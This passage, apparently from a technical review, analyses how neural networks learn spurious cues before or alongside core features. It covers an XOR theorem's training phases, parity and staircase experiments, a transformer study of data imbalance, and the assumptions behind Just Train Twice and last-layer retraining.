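1. **The signs align.** In about half of the neurons, the cue weight starts with the opposite sign to the output weight. The initial cue weights are so small that the gradient corrects them within about √(log D)/(η√D) steps, where η is the learning rate.
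2. **The cue weight grows exponentially.** This takes about log log D/η steps. The core weight can grow at a similar exponential rate, but it starts with a disadvantage of about √D, ignoring logarithms. By the end of this phase, the network's answer equals the cue on almost every input.
3. **The cue suppresses the core.** This phase takes up most of training. The majority examples have a margin of about m and the minority examples about −m. As m grows, the majority contributes less to the gradient, a form of gradient starvation, and the growth of the core weight shrinks by a factor of about e^(−m).

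The third phase is the only one that needs the condition on q. During it, the cue weight grows at a rate proportional to

1 − q − 1/(1 + e^(−m))

For large m this is about e^(−m) − q, so growth continues only while e^(−m) is larger than q. By the end of the analysis m is about log log D and e^(−m) is about 1/log D, so the minority share must be much smaller than 1/log D. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, 1/log D is about 0.12, but the theorem concerns a rate of decrease and doesn't determine whether a 5 per cent minority is small enough.

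### When the minority share stays constant

If q is constant, the cue weight stops growing when m = log((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 for a 10 per cent minority. The network then makes the best possible prediction from the cue alone. Each majority example has weight q in the gradient and each minority example has weight 1 − q, so the average weight is 2q(1 − q), compared with 1/2 at the start of training.

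The push towards the core feature is therefore 4q(1 − q) times what it would be without the cue. This factor is 0.36 for q = 0.1 and 0.04 for q = 0.01. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the same factor for a related family of tasks. The push is weaker but still positive, so the network can keep learning the core feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar turn this into a crossing time for an idealised single neuron, the time at which its core weight overtakes its cue weight. They neglect the effect of the growing core weight on the margins. With time measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, and an initial core weight of 0.001, their formula gives:

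| Minority share q | Growth rate of core weight | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 571 |

They present this as preliminary evidence. The growth rate, 2q(1 − q)log((1 − q)/q), also goes to zero as q approaches 1/2, where the cue carries no information and should be harmless. The rate goes to zero there because the idealised neuron's output weight is tied to its cue weight, so without a cue the neuron has no output. The lemma is therefore unreliable for nearly balanced data.

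The main simulations used D = 100 and batches of 5,000. The run that illustrates the three phases had 10 neurons and a 10 per cent minority, and its core weights stayed small. With larger minorities, several of the 10 neurons learned XOR around step 500, and networks with 50 neurons eventually classified both groups perfectly. The cue weights rose and then fell, but not to zero. Neurons with large core weights had small cue weights and vice versa, unlike the idealised neuron, which has both.

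### Core and spurious features learned together

Networks do not always learn the cue first. Qiu and colleagues vary the difficulty of both features using two families of functions of ±1 inputs. A parity function of degree d is the product of d coordinates, and a network has little to learn from until it has found all of them. A staircase function is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, where each term is the previous one multiplied by a new coordinate, so a network can learn it step by step.

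In experiments, two-layer networks with 100 neurons learned from fresh examples. When the cue was a parity function of degree 4, the core was a parity function of degree 10, and the minority was 10 per cent, the networks learned the cue first and the core much later. When the cue and core were staircase functions of degrees 7 and 14, the networks learned them together.

A simpler cue delayed learning of the core function more, but even a cue almost as complex as the core function delayed it. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, above which the delay increased sharply. Even when the cue agreed with the label 99 per cent of the time, the networks eventually learned the core function perfectly. This supports the idea that a constant minority share is enough, although the result required unlimited data. On limited data sets, the delay worsened final performance.

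Qiu and colleagues also found that the networks kept the cue after learning the core, and that different neurons carried the two features. Their loss function helps to explain why the cue remains. Suppose the core neurons add u to every example's margin, while the cue neurons add v for the majority and subtract v for the minority. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

(1 − q) log(1 + e^(−(u+v))) + q log(1 + e^(−(u−v)))

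For q = 0.1, the best cue weight v is 2.2 when u = 0 and 1.3 when u = 2. As u goes to infinity, minimising the loss over v gives a limit of ½ log((1 − q)/q), or 1.1, whereas Qiu and colleagues state that v goes to zero. The cue weight also settled at ½ log((1 − q)/q) in Nagarajan and colleagues' example with two ±1 features. The cue stops causing errors once u exceeds v, but it could cause them again if the core feature is hard to see, as with a boat in fog.

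This persistence comes from the loss function and does not require feature learning. In the two-block linear example with squared loss and unlimited data, the cue weight decayed exponentially to zero.

### When balanced data prevents learning

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports that balancing the data hindered learning in small transformers, although it should help if a cue delays the core feature. Each input is a list of five integers from 0 to 19. The label is whether their sum is odd or even, and the cue is whether the largest integer is odd or even.

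They trained networks with one or two layers, and one or two attention heads per layer, on 16,384 examples for 15,000 epochs. A run counted as a success if, at any check, it classified all 2,048 test examples in which the cue contradicted the label. The table shows the share of 30 runs (seeds) that succeeded:

| Examples that agree with the cue | 1 layer, 1 head | 1 layer, 2 heads | 2 layers, 1 head | 2 layers, 2 heads |
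|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 3% | 53% | 77% |

In the two-layer models, imbalance increased the success rate. In the one-layer models it mostly lowered it, leaving them stuck on the cue.

Chou and Hoang attribute the benefit to shortcut saturation. Once the model has learned the cue, it classifies the majority examples correctly and their gradients become small. The misclassified minority examples still have large gradients, which can reorganise the model if it has enough capacity. They suggest that in a one-layer model, the cue and the true rule compete for the same parameters.

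Measurements inside the models support part of this account. At 90 per cent agreement, a head in the two-layer, two-head models learned to attend to larger numbers. The rank correlation between its attention scores and the size of the numbers peaked at 0.98 and then fell to 0.68, while the head's output began to encode whether each number was odd or even. Successful runs ended with 22 per cent of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62 per cent in unsuccessful runs. At 50 per cent agreement, the rank correlation peaked at only 0.30. These results are correlational, and Chou and Hoang leave causal tests to future work.

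The gradient measurements are weaker evidence. At 90 per cent agreement, the average gradient on minority examples was 8.8 times as large as on majority examples in one-layer, one-head models, and 16.8 times as large in two-layer, two-head models. Once training has converged, the total gradients of the two groups must cancel, so if nine tenths of the examples belong to the majority, the average minority gradient must be nine times as large as the average majority gradient. The one-layer ratio is therefore about what we would expect from a stuck model. The two-layer ratio exceeds nine, but it was measured at the end of training, after most of those runs had already succeeded, so it cannot show why they succeeded.

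Results from a three-class version also suggest that saturation is not the whole explanation. The label was the remainder of the sum after division by 3, and the cue was the remainder of the first number. Two-layer, two-head models succeeded in 93 per cent of runs when the cue matched the label in 15 per cent of examples, in none when it matched in 33 per cent, and in 90 per cent when it matched in 50 per cent. At 15 per cent agreement, a model that uses only the cue can rule out an unlikely class but is right at most about 43 per cent of the time, so its loss cannot approach zero on most examples.

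Imbalance may instead help because learning the cue is a step towards learning the rule. To tell whether a sum is odd, a model has to encode whether each number is odd, and a correlated cue lets it reduce its loss by doing this for one number at a time, which balanced data does not. This would resemble the step-by-step learning of staircase functions, but Chou and Hoang did not test this explanation.

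The cue is also unlike a background, because it is computed from the same numbers as the label. In balanced data the cue carries no information about the label, so the failed models had failed to learn a difficult rule rather than fallen back on the cue. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that subsampling the majority reduces reliance on a cue. Chou and Hoang kept the number of examples fixed and did not test subsampling.

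The effect also varied between tasks and was not always stable:

- With integers from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head runs succeeded even at balance.
- In a three-class task based on the largest number, the best one-layer model succeeded in 50 per cent of runs and the best two-layer model in only 27 per cent.
- With stronger weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at 90 per cent agreement, but 15 of them later went back to relying mostly on the cue.

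### What two common remedies assume

Just Train Twice is a method for improving worst-group accuracy without group labels. It trains a first model briefly, takes the examples this model gets wrong to be the likely minority, and gives them more weight when training a second model. This works only if the first model at some stage has learned the spurious cue but not the core feature.

Qiu and colleagues tested how well this method and a similar one, Spare, identify the minority. They used the Jaccard score, which divides the number of examples in both the selected set and the true minority by the number in either. If a method selects 100 examples and 60 of them belong to a minority of 100, its score is 60/140, or 0.43. The methods worked well on data like the parity task, where the cue is much simpler than the core. On the staircase task and a harder set of paired images, their scores stayed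 below 0.5, and giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks favour these methods because the cues in those benchmarks are unusually easy. Fazla and Hashemi's selection method also uses early losses, so it may have the same weakness.

The XOR theorem describes a favourable case in which the network's errors identify the minority, because after the second phase it gets almost all of the majority right and almost all of the minority wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first model must train at least to the end of that phase, which takes about log log D/η steps. It must also stop before it learns the core, because the minority errors then disappear. The fixed-feature results suggest that, even with perfect selection, the extra weight on the minority will have little effect if the second model trains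 until it fits every example.

Last-layer retraining, also known as Deep Feature Reweighting, instead assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight in the final layer. The method freezes the other layers and fits a new final layer on data with balanced groups. The frozen layers act as a fixed feature map, so the theory of fixed features applies to this step, with learned features in place of random ones.

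In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, retraining worked mainly by reducing the final-layer weights on the cue neurons. The loss above predicts this, since with q = 1/2 the best v is zero for any u. Retraining helped most early in training, when the networks had learned the core only weakly. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with larger minorities, the neurons formed separate groups, which also fits the method's assumption.

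The assumption fails in the regime of the XOR theorem. Each neuron's weight on the cue is so large that the cue alone determines whether the neuron is active on almost every input. Among inputs with the same cue value, each neuron's output is therefore a linear function of the input. No weighted sum of such outputs can reproduce XOR, so a new final layer could not recover the core feature, no matter how much balanced data it was trained on.
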